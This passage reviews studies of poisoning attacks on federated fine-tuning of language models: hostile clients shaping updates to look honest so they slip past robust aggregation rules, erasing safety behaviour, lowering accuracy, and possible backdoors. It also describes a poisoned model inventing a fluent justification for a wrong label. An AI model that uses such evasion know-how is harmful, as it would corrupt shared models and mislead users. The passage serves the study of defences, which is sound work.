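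Dong and colleagues broke down corrupted answers by topic. On LLaMA-33B, whose BLEU score had not changed, the share of corrupted answers rose from 1.6 to 5.3 percent for subjective explanations but only from 1.8 to 3.2 percent for geography and engineering. On LLaMA-7B, the share for geography and engineering rose from 0.8 to 7.6 percent. Dong and colleagues describe this rise of 6.8 percentage points as an increase of 833 percent, which is correct but sounds more dramatic.

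A model can get much worse at a task without anyone noticing if nobody tests it on that task. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the honest clients trained only on mathematics. Under plain averaging, accuracy on mathematics rose from 80.0 to 83.5 percent, while MedQA accuracy fell from 56.9 to 26.2 percent. Under clipped clustering, which blocked most of the safety damage, MedQA accuracy fell only to 53.0 percent. The hostile clients may therefore have caused much of the loss under plain averaging, but without a clean run we can't tell how much came from ordinary forgetting.

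An attack can also do different amounts of harm to the shared model and to the copies that clients go on to train. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured both with five honest clients and two hostile ones. When Pythia, a small generative model, was fine-tuned to sort Yahoo! Answers questions by topic, the attack lowered the shared model's accuracy by about 13 points but that of the honest clients' own models by only 3.5. When DistilBERT, a small encoder, was fine-tuned to sort AG-News items, the clients' models lost more accuracy than the shared model, 12 points against 10. These client figures are averages too, so individual clients may have lost much more.

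### From encoders to generative models

Cai, Li and colleagues ran the same attack on one encoder and two generative models, so the results can be compared directly. The hostile clients shaped their updates to resemble honest ones in length and direction. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the shared model lost relative to a run without an attack. It includes two figures for Yahoo! Answers because the paper's text and results table give different values.

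| Model | Type | Parameters | AG-News | Yahoo!, text | Yahoo!, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | encoder | 67 million | 10 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Pythia | generative | 160 million | 26 | 13 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | generative | 500 million | 5.8 | 11 | 14.4 |

Attacks on accuracy also work on generative models, but the size of the loss varies by model. On AG-News, one generative model lost far more accuracy than the encoder and the other lost less. The strength of a particular attack also varies. ALIE lowered DistilBERT's accuracy but had much less effect on Qwen2.5. Because Qwen2.5 is both larger than DistilBERT and a different type of model, the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of model type.

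A generative model can also produce a justification for a wrong label. After the attack, Qwen2.5 classified a business story about Wal-Mart's weak sales as "World" and generated a fluent explanation that the story concerned international economic trends. An encoder would have returned only the wrong label. Accuracy counts both errors equally, although the explanation could mislead a user further. But the paper shows only two such examples and no explanations from a clean model, which might generate equally fluent justifications for its own mistakes.

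Robust aggregation rules protect both kinds of model less well when the clients' data differ. DnC and clipped clustering protected Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct when all the honest clients trained on MedQA. When half of them trained on mathematics instead, the model answered more than 80 percent of harmful requests under either rule. RoBERTa-large lost far more accuracy when each client held its own set of labels.

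A classifier like RoBERTa-large can only choose among fixed labels, so it has no safety behaviour to lose. It can still have a backdoor, such as one that makes it label any review containing a certain phrase as positive. Egger and colleagues did not test for backdoors, so one could be present even where they measured the smallest accuracy gaps. Their method lets a hostile client choose only one number per round, which should make a precise backdoor harder to plant, but that remains to be tested.
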